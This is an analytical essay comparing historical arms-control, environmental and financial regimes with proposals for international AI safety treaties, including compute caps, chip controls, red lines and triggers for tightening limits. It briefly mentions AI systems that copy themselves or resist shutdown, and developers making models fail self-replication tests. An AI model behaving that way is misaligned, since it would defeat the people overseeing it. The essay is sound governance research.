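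| Partial test ban, 1963, and NPT, 1968 | 3 founders of the test ban, about 190 NPT members now | Supplier guidelines, 1978 (10 years after the NPT) | India's test, 1974 | Yes, in nuclear trade, though India won an exemption | Tests moved underground, and fewer states than feared got the bomb | North Korea |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | A few dozen signatories; 189 in the biological and 193 in the chemical convention now | Biological ban, 1972 (47 years); inspected chemical ban, 1993 (68 years) | American renunciation of germ weapons; for gas, Iraq's attacks and the end of the Cold War | For chemicals, through trade limits | States destroyed declared gas stocks, but the Soviet Union made germ weapons in secret | Nobody |
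| CCW mine protocol, 1980 | Just over 100 in the amended protocol now; 122 signed the later ban, which has 162 members | Complete ban, 1997 (17 years) | A campaign, and a weak revision in 1996 | No | Members destroyed 55 million mines, and some outsiders held back | Five states left the ban |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; about 90 countries and organisations at Delhi | Company pledges at Seoul, 2024 (6 months) | The summits' own schedule | No | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks, some before the pledge | Nobody, though the United States and Britain refused the Paris text |

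The speed of an agreement is a poor guide to its results. The cloning ban took nine months and stopped nothing that a government wanted to do, while the chemical weapons ban with inspections took 68 years and led to the destruction of all declared stocks. Eight cases are too few to rank the conditions discussed below, because several of those conditions usually occur together.

### What came before stricter rules

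Many of the stricter rules followed a scandal or a scientific surprise, including the nuclear suppliers' guidelines, the cloning protocol and the reform of nuclear inspections after Iraq. But the Kyoto targets came from a scheduled review, and governments set the date for the Montreal talks before anyone had reported the ozone hole. Laurens and colleagues think that dramatic outside events may not be the best explanation for gradual change, and that what happens inside treaty bodies deserves more attention.

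Some shocks led to very little. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk produced only voluntary reports, and the birth of gene-edited babies in China did not change the Oviedo Convention's ban. Shocks have done most when they showed that an existing promise had failed and when a standing body could act on that failure, as in Iraq.

The rules for changing a treaty also matter. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) examined 691 environmental treaties and found that about half had an amendment procedure. Treaties with a procedure had 1.42 amendments on average, and those without had 0.10. The gap overstates a procedure's effect, since states that expect to revise a treaty are more likely to include one. The averages also imply that members have amended only about a quarter of the treaties with a procedure and about 4 percent of the others.

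Most of these procedures give every member a veto over new amendments. Where a majority can decide, reluctant members can often opt out, so members of the same treaty have different duties. The 2001 Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 chemicals, and its members later added 20. China has accepted 11 of the additions, India eight and Australia none. Bélanger and Morin also found that treaties among states of very unequal economic size are less likely to contain an amendment procedure, which suggests that the strongest members prefer to rely on their bargaining power.

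The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are unusual because they bind every member without new ratifications. A standing body can also acquire powers that its treaty never mentioned. Bodansky and Diringer describe how the members of the convention on trade in endangered species created a standing committee in 1979. The committee later began to recommend that members suspend trade with persistent violators, although no article of the convention provides for this. A standing body without a voting rule, like the climate conference, can do much less. Easy revision also has a drawback, since it was one reason the FDA dropped the Declaration of Helsinki.

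Rules were easier to strengthen when parties could detect breaches, as with poison gas and nuclear tests above ground. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance (2025)* treats the nuclear and chemical inspection systems as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Both are good precedents, though Iraq and Syria deceived their inspectors. Being able to detect breaches also doesn't guarantee that a treaty will take effect. The complete ban on nuclear tests has a working monitoring network but is still not in force.

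### What brought reluctant states in

Financial aid brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol on ozone. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* lists such aid among the conditions of the Protocol's success, along with alternative technologies and a clear scientific consensus. Neither the technologies nor the consensus was fully in place when the Protocol was signed in 1987. Aid does little to increase membership if countries outside a treaty also receive it, as they do for mine clearance.

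Trade limits worked on states and industries that had something to lose, such as the American chemical companies that wanted the Senate to approve the chemical convention. The biological convention and the mine ban have many members even though neither offers much that outsiders cannot get, but most of those members gave up little because they had no such weapons or no plan to use them. Withholding benefits from outsiders therefore seems to matter less for the number of members than for winning over the states that would have to change.

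The state that dominates an activity can speed up an agreement or stall it. American support helped produce the ozone limits, the supplier guidelines and the chemical inspections. The mine ban spread without the largest military powers, but states outside it hold most of the remaining mines. A dominant state's support can also be temporary, as the suppliers' exemption for India and the two American exits from the Paris Agreement showed.

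States have more often left demanding agreements than undemanding ones, as Canada did with Kyoto and five states did with the mine ban. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, though *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. No state has left the biological convention. The American order to leave the undemanding 1992 climate convention is an exception. A departure often suggests that a duty had become burdensome.

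### A case outside the set: money laundering

Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime to look legitimate. The United States made it a crime in the 1980s and did not want its banks to face rules that foreign rivals escaped, so in 1989 it worked with the other G7 countries and a few European states to create the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a book about the task force, explained its history in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center.

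FATF issues 40 recommendations, which are not legally binding. For instance, it recommends that governments require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. FATF has 39 members, 37 of them countries or territories, and they produce about 85 percent of the world's economic output, according to FATF (2022). Nine regional bodies promote the same standards elsewhere, and 206 jurisdictions have now committed to them. Most of these jurisdictions had no part in writing the rules, and Morse says early coercion helped build this network.

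The commitments were slow to produce laws. In 2001 fewer than ten countries had made it a crime to finance terrorism. The attacks of 11 September led to many new laws, but most had large gaps, and by 2009 only about 20 countries had strong ones. In February 2010 FATF began regularly publishing a list of countries that fell short. By about 2015, more than 100 countries had strong laws.

Experts from other governments grade a country on each of FATF's 40 recommendations, and on 11 measures of how well its system works in practice. A country can come under review if it fails 20 of the recommendations, or three of the six that FATF considers most basic. It gets time to improve before FATF names it publicly. Most named countries go on a "grey list" and work with FATF on their defects. FATF asks other governments to take action on countries on a much shorter blacklist, which in October 2026 contained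 only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

The grey list orders no penalties, but banks react to it:

1. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches.
2. Banks have no agreed way to measure a country's risk, so many put the FATF list into their risk models.
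3. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and some foreign banks stop doing business there.
4. The country's own banks then press their government to pass the laws that will get it off the list.

In the Philippines, firms that handle money sent home by workers abroad also lobbied for reform. Morse found that almost every listed country had a strong law on terrorist financing five years after listing, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. This gap may be partly because FATF told listed countries which specific defects to fix. But the countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest, which a general rise in concern about terrorism would not explain. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower than many listed countries.

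The task force's own figures show how much weaker the effect has been in practice:

| Share of assessed countries with a satisfactory rating, on average | FATF members | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Effectiveness in practice | 43% | 14% | 21% |

The overall figure for laws was only 36 percent in 2012. Of 120 countries assessed, 97 percent scored low or moderate on preventing laundering in banks and other businesses. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach to new laws. Even these scores come from governments grading one another, and nobody has good data on how much money criminals launder. Countries that adopted strong laws on terrorist financing later had fewer and less deadly attacks, but Morse does not think this proves the laws were the cause.

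Listing also harmed people who had nothing to do with crime. Banks found it easier to leave small, poor countries than to check customers there, and for a while no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. FATF has asked banks to judge customers individually, but it can't control how they respond.

FATF meets several of the conditions. It has a standing body that can revise its recommendations without ratification, the support of the largest economies, and a benefit that banks can withhold. Money for reluctant states played little part. The large shock of 2001 produced mostly weak laws, and the strong ones came nine years later, after the list. FATF could check a country's laws more easily than their effect, and the laws improved far more. Morse's article *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) adds that the pressure works only to the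 extent that countries compete for capital. That may explain why Iran and North Korea, already under heavy sanctions, have changed so little.

A recent change in British law will test how much of the pressure depends on legal duties. Since 30 June 2026, a FATF listing alone has required British firms to make extra checks only if the country is on the blacklist, according to HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026). If payments to grey-listed countries become quicker and cheaper, more of the pressure came from legal duties than Morse's account suggests.

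### Cases that mix the two routes

Few of these cases followed one route throughout. FATF began as a small club, but its regional bodies signed up nearly every country long before most had adequate laws. The nuclear rules went from a broad treaty to an exporters' club and then to a duty on every state. Kyoto's targets led to the European Union's stricter carbon market, and the Bletchley summit produced both a broad declaration and a smaller agreement on testing.

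In these mixed cases the broad text mostly supplied a shared aim, a legal basis or a forum, and a smaller group then wrote the rules that imposed burdens. The group succeeded when it controlled something outsiders needed, such as reactors or access to banks. The nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017 also built on a broad text, but its members control nothing the nuclear-armed states need.

Limiting an agreement's subject tended to keep powerful states in it. The United States, Russia and China all joined the ban on blinding lasers, and the United States and the Soviet Union founded the partial test ban. But the restricted activity usually continued in another form, as when nuclear tests moved underground. Settling one subject first can also leave room for a later agreement on another, as the biological weapons treaty did for the chemical weapons treaty. The attempt to ban every kind of human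 cloning at once produced no binding ban.

Limiting the membership kept powerful states out unless they were founders. The Oviedo Convention, the mine ban and the cluster munitions ban still lack the states whose conduct mattered most, despite years of growth. The ozone and supplier agreements avoided this problem because their founders already dominated the activity being regulated.

### Did the difficulty of the problem decide the outcome?

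Even if all of this is true, the order of steps may not have mattered. Easy problems may produce strict agreements that attract members, while hard ones may produce declarations that stay vague. The difficulty of the problem would then determine the route, and a government could not improve its chances by choosing another. Mitchell (2006) warns researchers about this in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, because the nature of a problem affects both how states design a treaty and the results used to judge it.

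The contrasts between ozone and climate, and between chemical and biological weapons, support the objection, because in both pairs the easier problem got the stronger treaty.

But results have also differed even when the problem was the same. China and India joined the ozone treaty once it had a fund, and strong laws on terrorist financing spread after FATF's list. Two sets of voting rules produced very different treaties on the same mines.

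These cases are better evidence about the effects of money, pressure and voting rules than about the effect of starting with a weak universal agreement or a strong narrow one. The mine treaties come closest to a comparison of the two routes. The strict treaty won more members, but the weak one kept the large powers. The difficulty of the problem probably explains most of whether an agreement worked at all. The agreement's design explains a good part of how fast it tightened and who joined.

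Better evidence could separate the two explanations. If order matters, members of a weak first agreement should adopt stricter rules earlier than similar states that stayed out, even when the cost of complying has not changed. If difficulty matters instead, both groups should adopt them at about the same time, when a cheap substitute or a new way to detect cheating appears. The timing of FATF's listings allowed a comparison like this, but few weak treaties have enough non-members for one.

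Researchers would also need to rate each problem's difficulty from records made before the negotiations. Success makes a problem look easy afterwards, and a treaty can make a problem easier, as Benedick argued about CFC substitutes.

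## Which AI safety commitments to seek first

Most proposals for international rules on AI fall into four groups. The first would start with a minimal text that every state can sign, and the second with strict, verified limits among the few states that have frontier AI. The third would start with a short list of prohibitions for all the major powers, and the fourth with national laws that other countries copy. The earlier cases suggest asking of each proposal who holds the technology, whether outsiders can check compliance, whether members can withhold something that other states want, and whether rival powers would both have to be founders.

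The answer to the last question is yes for any agreement that would slow AI development. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

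### A universal text with later protocols

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025) argues for including every country from the start, because AI's risks cross borders and no country can regulate them alone or escape them. The paper, whose contributors are mostly from Chinese companies and institutes, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations, partly because poorer countries have had little say so far.

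Legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas fear that a separate treaty on each AI issue would fragment the law, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023. A single framework convention could contain precise duties where governments agree and vague ones where they don't. Villalobos and Maas concede that such a text could be too broad, so they would name the future protocols in the convention itself, set dates for negotiating them, and create at the start the body that verifies compliance. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues have already listed nine possible protocols.

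The dates are the best part of this plan. Negotiators met the target date that the 1985 ozone conference set for a protocol, and they finished the nuclear test ban by the deadline set in 1995. Governments set no date when they promised "early agreement" on chemical weapons and good-faith talks on nuclear disarmament. The chemical weapons agreement took 21 years, and governments have not kept the disarmament promise.

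However, setting a date does not make governments willing to act, and a convention that works by consensus could stall as the climate talks have. To avoid this, its members would need a voting rule and an institution from the first day. But the United States opposes any new body to oversee AI, so not every government would sign a convention with those features. Without a voting rule and an institution, outsiders could check very little and members would have nothing to withhold.

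### Strict limits among the states with frontier AI

Most strict proposals regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Models trained with more operations tend to be more capable. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Developers would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors before carrying out runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

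The limit on unregistered hardware would prevent anyone from carrying out a banned run quickly. Owners would have to register any group of more than 16 H100s (a common AI chip) or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would forbid less. Developers could train models above a threshold unless AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case governments would have to make the developer pause. This would burden companies less, but compliance depends on the quality of the tests, and the British institute has said its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A limit on training operations measures danger more crudely, but inspectors can check it more easily. Scher and colleagues would have preferred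 to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Both treaties would need the United States and China as members. Their other great advantage is that AI chips are expensive, come from few manufacturers and use a lot of power. Under the draft treaty, authorities would find every cluster above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days, and the smallest covered clusters within two years. Satellites can help find the largest sites.

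AI chips can be compared with uranium, but the comparison has limits. Hatz lists the main objections, which are that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do much of the research, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. A trained model is also a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Inspectors who count chips could prevent new training but could not recover a leaked or published model. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, because it helps to know in advance which nuclear policies would fail for AI. According to one study in the review, Soviet spying on the American bomb programme shows how little time a leading state can expect to gain from secrecy.

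### Chips as a reason to join

The draft treaty would deny AI chips and the machines that make them to every state outside it. Hatz describes a similar proposal, "Chips for Peace" by Cullen O'Keefe, in which members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to non-members. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries that meet its standards, and that certified countries be required to restrict their AI trade with the rest.

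Chips could give the members of an AI agreement the kind of leverage that reactors gave the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as long as the members remain the main producers. Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which could not easily sign such a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States. Enforcement is a harder problem, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China.

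Any serious agreement would also need China as a founder, but the United States already restricts chip sales to it. The World Internet Conference objects that such controls have not stopped AI from spreading and leave less room for cooperation. American officials could answer that they can offer to ease the controls in return for inspections. That offer becomes less valuable as Chinese factories improve. Once China can export good chips of its own, the agreement's members cannot withhold chips from third countries without its consent. Access to chips is therefore a promising way to bring in other states after Washington and Beijing have agreed, but a poor substitute for an agreement between them.

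### A few prohibitions for every major power

In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It asks governments to agree on prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left, governments have not done so.

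The organisers do not endorse a particular list of red lines, but their examples include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and building systems that people cannot shut down. They argue that even rivals want to avoid a shared disaster, and they call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". A treaty would also need checks that auditors can carry out and an independent body to oversee them.

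Major powers have often stayed in agreements because the subject was narrow, as with blinding lasers and the partial test ban. But red lines for AI differ greatly in how much countries would have to give up and how easily outsiders could check compliance. A promise not to hand nuclear command to AI would probably be a small sacrifice, but no government would let a rival inspect its command system. A ban on self-improving systems would be a much larger sacrifice, because AI companies already use their models to build the next ones. The ban's exception for human authorisation could also leave it with almost no effect if a manager's signature were enough.

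IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to show that their systems will not cross a red line, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Inspectors would then not have to prove that a system is dangerous, but nobody can yet supply the guarantees or proofs for large models.

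Pressure to change the 14-day limit on embryo research began once scientists could keep embryos alive that long. AI red lines could face similar pressure, and developers may reach them soon. The campaign cites a 2024 forecast in which the median expert expected AI to be able to copy itself and spread across the internet in 2027. Governments that want such a line have a reason to agree on inspections now, while the promise still requires them to give up little.

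Some of the campaign's historical examples are weaker than it suggests. It credits the 2005 United Nations declaration on human cloning with a "crucial global norm", but the declaration let each government decide what it prohibited. The mine ban and the nuclear prohibition treaty do show, as the campaign argues, that smaller states can write binding rules without the largest powers, but red lines for frontier AI would do little without the United States and China.

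### National laws first

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes combining national rules with two international institutions and an American-led partnership of allies. It notes that national regimes for frontier AI are at an early stage and argues that harmonising their safeguards would help regulators and give companies more certainty.

A country can pass laws without its rivals' consent. Its regulators can also demand documents, enter laboratories and impose fines, which no international body can yet do for AI. Scholefield and colleagues propose that governments act on several measures without waiting for a treaty. Governments could order audits of developers' security, require cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much computing they use, and require reports of incidents. Incident reports could also build support for a treaty,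 since the public may respond only to harm that has already happened.

A large market can spread its rules abroad, because foreign companies must follow them to sell there. The European Union's AI Act already bars systems that break its rules from the European market. But this ban gives the Union little control over a model that a foreign company trains and uses only internally.

The 14-day limit and the early bans on CFC spray cans both began as national rules, and neither did the first countries much harm when others did not follow. A government that slows its own AI companies may lose a lead it cares about, and it learns nothing reliable about its rival's laboratories. National laws are therefore a good way to start reporting and audits, but a poor way to get restraint that a competitor could exploit.

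### How much can change during a negotiation

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs, counts a task as one AI can complete if a model succeeds half the time, and mostly uses software tasks. At that rate, the length doubles nearly seven times in two years, which is about a hundredfold increase. The ozone negotiators took somewhat longer than two years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol.

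The computation needed to train a language model to a given level also falls each year, by a factor of three according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. The table applies both rates to periods from past treaties and current proposals.

| Period | Where it occurs | Doublings of task length | Task length multiplies by | Operations needed fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency changes in the draft treaty | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
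| 1 year | Notice of withdrawal in the draft treaty | 3.3 | 10 | 3 |
| 2½ years | Vienna to Montreal | 8.3 | about 320 | 16 |
| 3 years | Review conferences in the draft treaty | 10 | about 1,000 | 27 |
| 5 years | Usual reviews of the nuclear and biological treaties | 16.7 | about 100,000 | about 240 |

The larger numbers are not forecasts. METR found that public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. A hundredfold increase would mean tasks of 2,700 hours, more than a year of one person's work. After five years the same arithmetic gives about 1,400 years of work, and nobody could build a test that long.

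The rate is also uncertain. METR put the task length at about an hour in March 2025. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, although the tasks have changed. At that rate, two years would bring a fiftyfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. The length of software tasks also doesn't directly measure danger, and a treaty that worked would slow the trend itself. But even at half the faster of these rates, two years would bring a tenfold increase. Negotiators would be writing rules for models much weaker than the ones in use when their treaty took effect.

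### Revision procedures and automatic triggers

With changes this fast, periodic conferences are too slow to update technical limits. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers would revise compute thresholds every year and others every couple of months. They would leave the task to the safety institutes.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. That is fast enough, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could let any tightening lapse. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments were slower but harder to stop, because a two-thirds majority could bind every party. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on AI.

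An automatic rule, like the one behind the Protocol's last CFC cut, could avoid part of this problem. To match progress in algorithms, an AI treaty could lower its compute cap by a factor of three every year unless its members voted to stop. If the members deadlocked, the treaty would stay as strict in practice as it was on the first day.

The cap could not keep falling for long. A cap of 10^24 operations would fall to about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which 16 H100s can reach in three days, and inspectors would have to watch equipment that universities and small companies own. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes frontier training more efficient, a far more intrusive rule that they admit is controversial.

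Other triggers could depend on what models can do. For example, inspections could become compulsory once any model passed an agreed test of whether it can copy itself. Governments would find this duty easier to accept before it applied to anyone. However, the trigger would be only as reliable as the test, and developers would have an incentive to make their models fail it.

### How states could leave or relax the limits

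A government is more likely to accept strict limits if it can see how they might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke, looked at the exit terms of eight past treaties and agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. None set conditions for ending the agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Most covered only withdrawal by individual members.

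Finke compares several ways to decide when to lift limits on AI. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether the danger has passed, and companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last years preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence of safety, because the dangerous models would be the ones the treaty held back. A council of experts could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its verdict.

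Finke would therefore let the agreement run for five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty of unlimited duration. Deadlock under Finke's plan favours a state that wants to resume development, because it can reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension, whereas the draft treaty favours a state that wants to keep the limits, because it can refuse to lift them.

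Past treaties show the risks of both permanent and expiring terms. Non-nuclear states lost much of their leverage when they made the NPT permanent in 1995, while the last limits on American and Russian arsenals lapsed in 2026. Negotiators could make an AI treaty's reporting and inspection duties permanent and let its limits on training expire unless the members renewed them. If renewal failed, governments would still know what their rivals were building.

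The two plans differ even more on individual withdrawal. Finke proposes four months' notice, because companies have built a frontier data centre in about that time. After that, a member that saw an outsider catching up would be free to respond. Four months is shorter than the notice period in almost three-quarters of the 86 international agreements in one study. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and before leaving, the state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip factories or put them permanently out of use.

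A government that has decided to leave because it believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to hand over its chips. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger measure, switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but leave it out of their text. The mine ban gives reason to expect trouble here, since its wartime rule probably encouraged threatened states to leave early.

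### Would a small club provoke rivals or lack legitimacy?

Critics argue that states left out of small clubs will see the clubs as a way to preserve the members' lead. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for that reason. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals cannot be expected to accept a plan that locks in one country's advantage. This objection is strong against an alliance of democracies that withholds chips from China, but much weaker against a treaty that the United States and China found together. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among their treaty's drawbacks, and that loss makes the treaty easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

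The harder objection concerns countries other than the United States and China. Those two would form the draft treaty's initial council and could amend it for all members by agreeing with each other. Members could also sabotage or, as a last resort, attack data centres in countries that never joined, if they had credible evidence of a project to build superhuman AI. The draft requires such attacks to be proportionate and to stop once the threat is gone, and members would agree not to treat them as aggression. A non-member would not be bound by that agreement and might retaliate.

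Unequal treaties such as the NPT have attracted many members, but the NPT gave its non-nuclear members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return, and many still resent the bargain. The ozone treaty is a better model because it gave developing members an equal say over stricter limits and over its fund. The United States and China could keep their vetoes over compute limits and still give other states an equal say in how members share access to AI and spend common money. Governments that build no frontier AI would probably care more about that access than about the compute limits.

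### A first step between Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues also describe, without recommending it, one way governments could reach their treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. They would then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. Compute caps and trial inspections would follow, and other countries would join along the way. The two governments have already agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

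Advance notice of large training runs looks like the best next commitment. It involves the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, and would not require either to reveal its code or give up its lead. Satellite images and electricity use would let each side check part of the other's declarations. Scholefield and colleagues rate remote monitoring as easier to put in place than inspections. National reporting laws would give each government the information it had to share, so both countries could pass those laws during the talks.

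However, notice alone doesn't restrain anyone. Such a measure can easily become permanent without leading to inspections, as the yearly reports under the biological weapons convention show. The two governments could reduce that risk by setting a date in the same text for talks on caps and inspections. The date would have to be soon, because if each of the first two stages took two years, the caps would come after more than 13 doublings at METR's rate.

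Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is ready to accept caps today. But Hatz reports that, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the atomic bomb made governments take proposals seriously between 1944 and 1951 that would normally have looked naive. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect for a short time. Governments could use that time better if they already had a text and inspectors who had practised on real data centres.
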